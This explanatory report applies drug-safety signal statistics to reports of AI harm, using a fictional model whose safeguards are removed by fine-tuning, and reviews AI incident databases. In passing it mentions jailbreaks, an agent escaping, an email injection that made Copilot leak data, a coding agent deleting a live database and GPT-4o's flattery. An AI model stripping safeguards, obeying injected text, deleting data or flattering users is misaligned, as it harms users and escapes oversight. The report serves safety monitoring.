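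Other industries report near misses separately. US medical device makers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other staff since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not punish a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

A duty to report every AI near miss would give regulators too many reports, because almost any successful jailbreak could have led to serious harm. A narrower rule would require a report when a safeguard failed against a danger on the EU's list and only luck or an outsider prevented the harm. An agent that escapes but finds nothing to attack would qualify. So would a jailbreak that reliably produces instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium, but not one that makes a model swear. An uncensored copy would usually not need its own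 report, since regulators already know that people make them. It would be worth reporting if the provider had justified the model's release by claiming that its safeguards would survive fine-tuning.

Near misses are also less urgent than injuries. A provider could report the most serious ones within days and send the rest as quarterly totals, with a few examples of each type. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for many events. If a full report would distract engineers from fixing the problem, they favour a simple notice first. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports, so that nobody is punished for finding a problem.

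Providers that look hardest for near misses will find the most. If regulators or newspapers took a high count as a sign that a company is dangerous, providers would have a reason to test less and keep fewer records. Confidential reporting reduces this risk, and so could a promise not to fine companies over near misses they report promptly. The promise should not cover near misses a company hid, or harm that occurred because it failed to fix a problem it had reported.

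## How drug regulators find a signal in reports

The FDA received more than two million reports of suspected harm from medicines in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026). Nobody can study them all closely, so regulators use statistics to decide which ones to examine. They look for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new harm and call for investigation but do not prove a cause. The main method needs only four numbers. A regulator could apply it to reports about AI models, though misuse complicates the comparison in ways that ordinary side effects do not.

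### Why reports give no rate of harm

A rate of harm is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, the amount of use during which they could have occurred. Regulators cannot calculate this rate from reports alone, because many events go unreported and reports do not show how many people took a drug and stayed well. The health records in the FDA's Sentinel system do include those people.

Suppose a regulator has received 24 reports of harm from copies of a fictional open-weight model, Model A, that people had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. That number is alarming if people have used such copies for a thousand hours in total, but it may be surprisingly low if they have used them for ten million. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because most of the copies run on private computers.

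Disproportionality analysis works around the missing exposure data by testing whether an event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of all other products' reports. A widely used drug will have more reports of heart attacks than a rarely used one, but it will also have more reports of rashes and headaches, so its popularity has little effect on those shares.

### The two-by-two table

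Suppose the regulator has 10,000 reports about AI models, 1,000 of them about Model A.

| | Harm after a safeguard-removing fine-tune | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 24 | b = 976 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 90 | d = 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 114 | 9,886 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of Model A's reports by its share of the others:

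- PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (24/1,000) / (90/9,000) = 2.4% / 1% = 2.4

The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from about 1.5 to 3.7. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the event with all other events instead of with the total:

- ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc = (24 × 8,910) / (976 × 90) ≈ 2.43

The two ratios are almost the same when the event is rare, as it is here.

The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports that Model A would have if models and events were unrelated. This expected count, E, is Model A's share of all reports multiplied by the total number of reports of the event:

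- E = 1,000 × 114 / 10,000 = 11.4
- IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)] = log₂(24.5 / 11.9) ≈ 1.04

An IC of 0 means the regulator has received as many reports as expected, and each additional point means twice as many. Model A therefore has slightly more than twice the expected number. Model A's own reports count towards E, so E is 11.4 rather than the 10 that the other models' 1% alone would give.

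A chi-squared test measures how far the four counts are from those expected if there were no association. The result is about 15.65. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large roughly once in 13,000 tries.

The PRR also depends on how many reports there are of other problems, so a PRR of 2.4 does not mean that Model A is 2.4 times as dangerous as other models. Suppose Model A's provider fixes a fault that had caused 500 of the model's other reports. The same 24 reports would then make up 4.8% of the remaining 500, and the PRR would double to 4.8, even though the model had become safer.

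The FDA's white paper on data mining therefore warns against interpreting such an association as causal or as related to risk. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), however, notes in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) that drugs with higher ratios also tend to have higher relative risks in epidemiological studies. The two statements are compatible, because a correlation across many drugs does not give the risk of any one drug.

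### Small counts and shrinkage

Ratios based on very few reports can be highly misleading. Suppose one of the other models, the little-used Model B, has only five reports, one of which is of this kind. That single report gives Model B a PRR of 17.7, more than seven times Model A's.

The IC formula prevents this by adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts. Model B has one report against an expected count of 0.057, a raw ratio of about 17.5. The addition lowers that ratio to 1.5/0.557, or about 2.7, but lowers Model A's only from 2.11 to 2.06. Statisticians call this pull towards 1 shrinkage. It is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the data with a starting assumption, in this case that the product and the event are unrelated. The assumption has less influence when there are more reports, so it changes Model A's ratio, based on 24 reports, much less than Model B's.

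The IC's lower 95% limit makes the difference clearer. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a 2026 study of eye drops, gives the usual formula:

- lower limit = IC − 3.3 × (a + 0.5)^(−0.5) − 2 × (a + 0.5)^(−1.5)

The lower limit is 0.36 for Model A and −2.35 for Model B. Only Model A counts as a signal, because its lower limit is above zero.

The FDA's main method calculates an empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). Its starting assumption is estimated from the whole database instead of always adding a half. rOpenSci's *Introduction to pvEBayes* describes the underlying model, which treats each count as varying randomly around λ × E, where λ is the true ratio for that product and event. The method assumes that the values of λ come from a mixture of two distributions, broadly one for signals and one for everything else, and fits the mixture to all the pairs in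 the database. It then combines the fitted mixture with each pair's own count to estimate that pair's λ. Model A's EBGM depends on every other pair as well, so the four numbers in the table are not enough to calculate it.

In the FDA's data, shrinkage reduces a raw ratio of 10,000 to an EBGM of about 1 for a pair with only one report. A pair with two reports needs a raw ratio of around 10,000 to reach an EBGM above 5, while a pair with 20 reports needs only about 10.

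Requiring at least three cases reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a real danger until more people have been harmed. The EMA therefore keeps a list of "designated medical events", which medicines cause so often that reviewers should look at any report of them, whatever the statistics. A regulator of AI would need a similar list so that it could investigate a single report that a model had helped make a nerve agent, without waiting for two more cases.

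### The usual thresholds

Regulators and researchers set thresholds on these measures to decide which pairs to investigate. Evans, Waller and Davis proposed the thresholds for the PRR in 2001. *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer*, a 2026 study, applies typical thresholds to all four measures.

| Measure | Common threshold | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and three or more reports | 2.4, with chi-squared of 15.65 and 24 reports: signal |
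| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1 and three or more reports | Lower limit of 1.5: signal |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0, often with three or more reports | Lower limit of 0.36: signal |
| EBGM | Lower 90% limit (called EB05) above 2 | Requires the whole database |

*The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule the EMA uses for EudraVigilance, the EU's database of drug reports. The EMA calculates the reporting odds ratio (ROR) separately in five regions of the world. A drug-event pair becomes a signal if the lower limit of the ROR's confidence interval is above 1 in at least one region, there are at least five reports (three if the medicine is under additional monitoring), and the event is on a list of important medical events.

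Model A would pass the statistical part of this rule if all the reports came from one region. If they came evenly from all five, each region would have about five reports of the harm, the lower limits would fall below 1, and there would be no signal.

According to the EMA's guideline, the choice of threshold affects the results more than the choice of measure. To limit false alarms, it recommends requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio. A rule that requires a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 2 could easily miss a drug that raises the risk of a common illness by half, even though such a drug can harm a great many people.

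### When misuse makes the comparison misleading

The EMA would probably object to the Model A example. Besides the patient's symptoms, reports can record abuse, misuse or overdose, and the EMA's guideline calls comparing medicines on codes for these events "unnecessary and potentially misleading". A report of misuse clearly involves the product, so statistics aren't needed to find the link. The same code can also mean very different things for different products.

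Strangers can misuse some models, but not others, by removing their safeguards. Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,000 reports about other models concern open-weight models, and that these include all 90 reports of harm after safeguard removal. Such harm then accounts for 3% of the reports about other open-weight models and 2.4% of those about Model A, which gives Model A a PRR of 0.8. The original signal came entirely from including models that people can't download in the comparison.

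The EMA recommends showing the number of misuse reports beside each suspected reaction, because misuse can change a reviewer's view of what caused the reaction. An AI regulator could likewise record the harm and its circumstances separately. It would compare models on harms such as fraud or cyberattacks, and show reviewers how many of the cases involved an altered copy. Comparing open-weight models with one another on safeguard removal might still reveal a model whose refusals are unusually easy to remove.

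Restricting the comparison to similar cases often helps with medicines too. According to the EMA, analysing age groups or regions separately in large international databases finds more real reactions and produces fewer false alarms than analysing all reports together. Small databases may not benefit, because splitting them leaves too few reports in each group.

### How other products can hide a signal

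Return to the original table, and suppose that a newspaper runs a series about altered AI models. Its readers send in 410 more reports of harm after safeguard removal, all of them about models other than Model A. Those models now have 500 such reports out of 9,410, or 5.3%:

- PRR = 2.4% / 5.3% ≈ 0.45

The ROR falls to 0.44 and the IC to −1.05. Model A seems to have fewer than half the expected number of reports, although the model has not changed and the regulator still has the same 24 reports. This effect is called masking.

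An analyst can undo it by removing the product responsible from the comparison. Suppose all 410 reports concern Model C, which already had 2,000 reports, 20 of them of this kind. Without Model C, the other models have 70 such reports out of 7,000, or 1%, and Model A's PRR is 2.4 again. But the analyst first has to suspect Model C.

Masking can be severe in real data. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a 2026 study of bone death, examined 34 negative controls, which are drugs that should not cause the condition. Their odds ratios should have been close to 1, but the median was 0.16. HIV drugs involved in lawsuits and drugs that slow bone loss accounted for 58% of all cases. Removing the reports about these drugs raised the median to 0.38, and removing reports about steroids as well raised it to 0.44.

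*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* (2026) notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. A database of AI harms would probably be much smaller, with a few famous models accounting for most of the reports, so masking could be a bigger problem there.

The EMA also warns that narrow groups make masking more likely. If all the drugs in a group cause the same reaction, none of them will stand out. Similarly, if every open-weight model loses its refusals after ten training examples, a comparison among open-weight models will produce no signal, because disproportionality analysis only finds models that are worse than their competitors.

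### Missing, prompted and duplicate reports

Most adverse reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir, covered 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median unreported share was 94%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, it was still 85%.

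Even severe reactions can go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of a patient's skin detach, and many patients die. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, but its monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

Multiplying reports to correct for underreporting gives only a rough estimate of the number of cases. If people report 6% of cases, Model A's 24 reports would mean 400 cases. But in the middle half of the studies in the 2006 review, the share reported ranged from 2% to 18%, which would mean between about 130 and 1,200 cases. There is also no reason to expect people to report harm from AI as often as doctors report drug reactions.

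Even heavy under-reporting can leave the odds ratio unchanged. If people report every kind of harm from Model A half as often as harm from other models, *a* and *b* both halve, and the ratio stays at 2.43. If people seldom report harm from altered copies of any model, *a* and *c* fall by the same proportion, so the ratio again stays the same. The ratio becomes misleading when people report one event unusually often for one product. If they reported 14% of the harm from altered copies of Model A and 6% of the harm from altered copies of other models, this difference alone could explain nearly all of the signal.

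Publicity can have this effect. If the newspaper had written about Model A and prompted 100 extra reports of harm from its altered copies, the model would have had 124 such reports out of 1,100, and a PRR of 11.3. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* (2025) calls this rise in reports of a newly identified harm the notoriety effect. Publicity about one drug can also increase reports about similar drugs. Under the Weber effect, reports increase soon after a product's launch and later decline. A newly released AI model could therefore seem to be getting safer only because people had lost interest in reporting its faults.

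Duplicate reports can create a false signal. Suppose the 24 reports describe only 12 events, each reported once by the victim's bank and once by the police. Without the duplicates, Model A has 12 such reports out of 988. The PRR falls to 1.2, with an interval of about 0.7 to 2.2, and the signal disappears. A drug reviewer can often match two reports by the patient's age, the dates and the diagnosis, but a bank and the police may describe the same AI-related fraud so differently that nobody notices the duplicate.

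Regulators can also watch for sudden changes in the number of reports about a product. The EMA suggests this for problems that develop over time, such as a manufacturing fault or growing abuse of the product. The method would suit jailbreaks, which can spread within days. However, the number of reports also rises when more people use the product or read about it in the news. Tracking the disproportionality ratio over time is less affected by these changes, but the ratio responds slowly once many old reports have accumulated. The EMA notes that researchers have done little to test how well either approach works.

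### Thousands of comparisons

A regulator that tests 50 models for 40 kinds of harm makes 2,000 comparisons. Even if all the models are equally safe, about 2.5% of the comparisons, or roughly 50, will have a lower 95% limit above 1 by chance. Requiring at least three reports removes some of these false signals.

The strictest common correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall chance at 5%, a result must be rarer than one in 40,000 to count as a signal. Model A's result, at one in 13,000, would no longer qualify.

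The study of ROS1 inhibitors used a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the signals instead of trying to avoid all false alarms. The method ranks the results from strongest to weakest and loosens the requirement for each result down the list. Model A would pass if at least three of the other 1,999 comparisons gave results as strong as its own.

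Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015) ask in their title, *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?* It makes sense to tolerate quite a lot of false alarms, because a missed signal can lead to deaths, while a false one takes up some of a reviewer's time. But reviewers who are busy with false alarms have less time for real signals.

Candore and colleagues measured how the number of reports by itself affects the number of signals. Since November 2017, companies have had to send the EMA reports of non-serious reactions in Europe as well as serious ones. Adding the non-serious reports increased the number of signals by 5.5%. The researchers then repeated the analysis with the same drugs and reactions paired at random, so that the additional reports contained no real information. The number of signals still rose by 4.4%. A regulator that required AI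 companies to report every minor incident might likewise get more signals without learning much more about real dangers.

### How well the methods work

Researchers test these methods on reactions that regulators have already confirmed, by checking whether the old reports would have produced a signal and how early. The EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) covered 191 products over about three and a half years, during which regulators added 405 important reactions to the official product information. Reports counted as a signal if there were at least three of them and the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) had a lower confidence limit above 1.

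The statistics would have detected 217 of the reactions (54%) earlier than the established methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. They would have detected 79 later and missed 109 during the study period. The regulator would have had to assess 1,561 signals, or 7.2 for each reaction detected earlier. The EMA concluded that the statistics should supplement the established methods rather than replace them, though the assessment work seems worthwhile for a gain of more than two years.

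Candore and colleagues report a seemingly much worse result. The EMA's current rule detected only 11.2% of the reactions listed in products' official information, and 13.6% of its signals matched a listed reaction. The detection rate was low mainly because 81% of the listed reactions had never appeared in a report. Many had presumably been identified in clinical trials. According to the study's supplement, 7,256 of the 37,154 listed reactions had at least one report, and 4,143 produced a signal. The rule therefore detected 57% of the listed reactions that had been reported, which were the only ones it could detect.

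When the comparison covered only reactions identified or confirmed after a drug went on the market, detection rose to 25.7%, but only 4.2% of the signals were correct. Lowering the minimum from five reports to three raised detection to 28.0% and reduced the share of correct signals to 3.0%. The study counts every signal that does not match a listed reaction as false, but a few of these signals could be real reactions that nobody has confirmed yet.

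Testing a method on well-known reactions can make it look more accurate than it is, because publicity produces more reports. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) tried to avoid this in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. They selected 62 reactions that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013, along with 75 drug-event pairs with no known link. They then applied the FDA's method to reports from earlier years.

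Accuracy here is the chance that the method scores a real reaction higher than an unrelated pair, where 50% is no better than guessing. It was 81% with all the data up to 2013, 77% with data up to the end of 2011 and 70% with data up to the end of 2007. The method can give useful warnings years ahead, but earlier warnings are less reliable.

The median EBGM of the real reactions was only 1.65, even with all the data. At least half of them would therefore have failed the common threshold of an EB05 above 2. Harpaz and colleagues also left out drug abuse, misuse, dependence and withdrawal, because the relevant cases are hard to identify in the data. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would detect misuse, the problem that matters most for altered AI models.

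The choice of formula makes little difference. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* compared the IC and the EBGM on two sets of drug reactions, using the same measure of accuracy. The IC scored 67% and 62%, and the EBGM scored 66% and 60%. An AI regulator would gain more from improving the reports it receives than from refining the formula.

### From a signal to a decision

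Doctors had used propylthiouracil and methimazole interchangeably for more than 60 years to treat children with Graves' disease, which makes the thyroid overactive. When FDA scientists compared reports about the two drugs, they found strong signals for severe liver injury with propylthiouracil but not with methimazole. The signals for propylthiouracil were stronger in patients aged 17 or under than in older ones. The 90% intervals for the two drugs did not overlap in any age group. Since both drugs treat the same disease, the disease was unlikely to explain the difference.

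The FDA already expected liver damage from propylthiouracil, but its scientists were surprised that methimazole was safer. This meant that most patients had a better alternative.

Before a regulator acts on such a signal, its staff read the individual reports and judge whether the drug caused the harm. Many use the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions with points for each answer. Suppose a girl develops liver failure two months after starting propylthiouracil:

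- Other conclusive reports of this reaction exist: +1
- The harm began after she took the drug: +2
- She improved when she stopped taking it: +1
- Doctors found no other likely cause: +2
- Blood tests confirmed the damage: +1

If the other five questions add nothing, the total is 7. A score of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5–8 means it probably did, 1–4 means it possibly did, and 0 or less means it is doubtful that it did. If the doctors had found that she also had viral hepatitis, that question would have subtracted one point instead of adding two, and the total of 4 would have made the drug only a possible cause.

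AI can help with this work, but so far it has had trouble with the hardest question, which is whether something else could have caused the harm. Lopez and colleagues had AI agents collect evidence on 1,562 drug-event combinations, and a human assessor used that evidence to score each case. The final classification matched the experts' in 79.4% of cases. The scores for other possible causes matched in 85.4%, but after correcting for matches expected by chance, agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agents ran on models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

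In June 2009 the FDA announced that it had found 32 reports of serious liver injury with propylthiouracil and five with methimazole. In April 2010 it added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to propylthiouracil's label. Doctors now mainly reserve the drug for women who need treatment in the first three months of pregnancy, when methimazole can cause birth defects.

A signal can also lead to no action. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of the potential signals it is evaluating, and its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that a listed drug does not necessarily have the risk. The FDA may find no link, change the label, require a programme to manage the risk, collect more data, or have the drug suspended or withdrawn. For example, when reports suggested that cholesterol-lowering statins might cause the nerve disease ALS, the FDA checked clinical trials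 and found no higher rate of the disease among patients who took statins.

For Model A, reviewers would have to check whether each copy came from that model, whether someone had removed its safeguards, and whether the criminals could have obtained the same help from an unaltered copy. The regulator could settle the matter with an experiment, asking the provider to fine-tune Model A and several similar models on the same harmful examples and compare how quickly each one stops refusing. This would take days and would not require waiting for more victims to send in reports.

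## What reports of AI incidents can and cannot show

Drug regulators' statistics need a large collection of reports that each name a product and a harm. No such public collection exists for AI. The best-known records of harm from AI come from news stories, which often leave out the model's version and whether anyone had altered it. These records can show that a kind of harm happens, but not how often or whether it is becoming more likely.

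### Databases made from news stories

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, depends on volunteers to send in news articles and other documents. Human editors then group the ones about the same event into one incident. The database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined it in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Just 123 named people had sent in 84% of the submissions, and most contributors submit articles they happen to read.

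The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and mostly automatic monitor. It uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then pick out incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in total.

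*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both databases with a third and found 9,001 separate incidents between 2016 and September 2026. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them.

A harm enters these databases only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved and tells a journalist or an editor. Google's Gemini made headlines when it told a student to die, but a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot usually goes unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that such slow harms are probably undercounted. None of its records contains a child's own account. English-language stories are also overrepresented.

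The date a record was added can also mislead readers about when the incident happened. Many of the 109 records that the AI Incident Database (2026) added between February and April describe older events, some of which an editor found by searching Balkan news sites. A chart of records by date added would therefore show a rise caused by more searching rather than by more incidents.

Self-driving cars are a rare case where news-based incident counts can be checked against official ones, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 2019 to early 2025. The news-based AI Incident Database (AIID) never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear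 relationship and 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

### When the count rises and the rate falls

The number of reports depends on three things:

- reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Suppose reported incidents rise from 200 to 400 in a year, while the number of users grows from 10 million to 30 million. The rate falls from 20 reports per million users to about 13. If people reported the same share of harms in both years, harms per user fell by about a third, even though the number of reports doubled.

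The share of AI harms that reach the news may have changed. If reports fell by a third, but journalists lost interest and that share fell by half, the true rate of harm rose by a third. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, identifies two opposing effects on the share. Public attention to AI produces more reports, while routine use makes each failure less newsworthy. The study describes the second effect as probably much stronger.

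Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose a famous chatbot and an obscure one each harm 100 people per million users. If people report 20% of the famous chatbot's harms and 10% of the obscure one's, the databases will show 20 cases per million users for the famous chatbot and 10 for the obscure one, so the famous one will look twice as dangerous.

TIME reported that incidents of malicious AI use had risen eightfold since 2022. That figure isn't adjusted for how much AI was used, so it cannot show whether any given use had become more dangerous. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this does not measure risk either, since the proportion also falls when newspapers write more about AI companies' stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's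 share of coverage, which is a good way to study media attention.

Incident rates are straightforward to calculate from official data. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven grew from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

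### Asking a precise question first

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for much worse data than this. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and classifies the trend.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
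| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The best estimates come from an authoritative source such as a crash registry. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources. If that isn't possible either, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate and calls the question unclassifiable.

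The main case study is about conversations where people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as a harmful event if the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
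| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result is "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. This gives a 95% range for the change in the harmful share that runs from a fall of about 82% to a rise of about 73%. Their method gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is uncertain, so these weights are not ordinary probabilities. Without that step, "mitigating" would get about 82%.

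The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's data. The company had published the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning and the share of bad answers its models gave in tests, and Mengesha and colleagues applied both figures to every chatbot. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers, so the fall from 60% to 33% is essentially OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI had tested them on particularly challenging conversations, so the figures in the millions are probably too high, though the direction could still be right.

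Raw counts from news databases can greatly exaggerate a rise in incidents. A search of the OECD monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

The method works poorly for deliberate harm, because attackers do not register their attempts and nobody counts most failed attacks. In one industry dataset, breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but no source recorded how many involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues abstained from judging AI-assisted attacks on large financial companies, as well as investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio).

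A question about fraud committed with uncensored copies of Llama would almost certainly get the same answer. One expert might guess that such copies handle ten thousand fraudulent requests a year and another might guess ten million, and neither could prove the other wrong.

### Borrowing phases from epidemiology

Abraham and colleagues place each type of harm in one of six phases, much as health agencies describe an epidemic: no evidence of harm, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic without effective controls, endemic with effective controls, and rare because of those controls. Their software first corrects the incident counts for late reports, growth in exposure and media attention. The phase is meant to guide the response, from early monitoring to mandatory reports and audits.

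The approach was tested by assigning phases to self-driving cars twice, once from the news-based counts and once from California's collision reports. The two results agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. More than half of the months fell in the "no evidence" phase when the news-based counts were used, and none did when the collision reports were used.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the software as one source of evidence. They demonstrate this by using reports in the AI Incident Database to identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded or stopped testing. This is weak evidence that a panel of experts would succeed, because they had already analysed the official data. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in risk came mostly from changes in miles driven. Nobody could assume the same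 about modified AI models, because some people modify them to remove the safeguards.

The study's second case, deepfakes, is closer to open-weight models. There is no register of who uses deepfake tools, so the study measured exposure by how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular ones on GitHub. Adjusted for exposure, risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for 43 months. The finding held under different statistical settings, but bookmarks are a poor measure of use, and one person can make thousands of deepfakes.

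### Reports from the people affected

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest instead collecting reports from anyone affected by a particular AI system about their own experience of it. An organisation would combine the reports and act when a pattern emerged. The researchers know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use. Something similar happened informally when users' complaints on social media helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw its excessively flattering GPT-4o update. But the flattery was funny and easy to demonstrate in a post. Complaints about a fault that affected only a few users, or took months to do damage, might never have spread.

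How an organisation uses reports matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. US health agencies search vaccine reports for side effects that appear unusually often, and have found several.

Reports arrive one at a time, and a regulator that repeats an ordinary statistical test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many reports arrive. The tests were designed to find groups of people who suffer more harm than others, but they could also be used to find versions of a model that cause more harm than others.

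One of the tests works like a series of bets. Say that ten versions of a model are in use and version 7 handles 10% of conversations. The regulator wants an alarm if version 7 accounts for more than twice its share of the reports, which is 20%. It gives the version a score of 1 and updates the score after each report:

- a report about version 7 multiplies the score by 1 + (1 − 0.2) = 1.8
- a report about any other version multiplies it by 1 + (0 − 0.2) = 0.8

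If exactly 20% of reports concern version 7, the score stays the same on average, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, just as a gambler at fair odds seldom turns $1 into $200. With ten versions and an alarm at 200 for each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, however long the regulator keeps watching. If 40% of reports concern version 7, the alarm typically goes off after about 50 reports. The full method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

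The guarantee covers only errors due to chance. The regulator still needs to know that version 7 handles 10% of conversations, and to have a limit on how much more readily people report that version's harms. If they report them at most 1.25 times as readily as average, an alarm means the true risk is at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 times the average. If they might report them twice as readily, an alarm does not show that the risk is above average.

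Dai and colleagues tried their tests on old reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The tests identified men aged 18 to 29 as the first group at higher risk, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and threshold. The fastest result came from a version whose guarantee is only approximate. The researchers also knew which side effect to look for, whereas a regulator monitoring a new AI model would have to track many kinds of harm at once.

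*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring medical AI after release using statistical tests with known error rates. It cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for such monitoring. The proposal covers models that make predictions, such as diagnoses, but not language models.

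Individual reports work best when the user is the person harmed. A man whose chatbot advised him to stop taking his medicine can report it and attach the conversation. Users who misuse a model, such as a fraudster who has an uncensored model write a fraudulent letter, have no reason to report it.

### What signal detection for altered models would need

The statistics used to detect drug side effects from reports could work for altered models only if each report identified the copy involved. A hash identifies a file, but each compressed version of an uncensored model has a different hash. If ten people reported harm, one for the uncensored model and one for each of nine compressed copies, no file would reach the usual minimum of three reports. A useful identifier would therefore link each file to its parent and list later changes, including any adapter. Where the parent is unknown, tests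 of the weights could sometimes identify it. The report should also record filters and standing instructions, because two companies can run the same file with very different safeguards.

Databases would also need a common list of events. The AIID and another public database, AIAAIC, have different data fields, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), so nobody can simply combine their counts. A common list seems feasible, because when Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models sort incidents into 24 types of risk, the models' labels agreed closely, scoring 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

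A list of AI incidents should separate harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) does this for 487 events involving AI agents. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database. In another, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but no customer was harmed. Of the 285 records that came from security disclosures or research demonstrations, only five involved harm. If a regulator counted both kinds together, a model that researchers test often would look dangerous.

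Even a careful registry's figures depend on who publishes incident reports. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. When Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that supplied the most records, the figure rose to 40%. They warn that neither figure is a failure rate.

Rates and the betting test require exposure data, although disproportionality ratios do not. Providers could publish monthly totals of conversations for each version of their hosted models, and companies that host open-weight models could do the same without revealing any prompts. OpenAI made the self-harm estimate possible by publishing a single percentage on suicidal planning. There would still be no total for copies that people run privately, so a regulator could compare hosted copies with one another but not with private ones.

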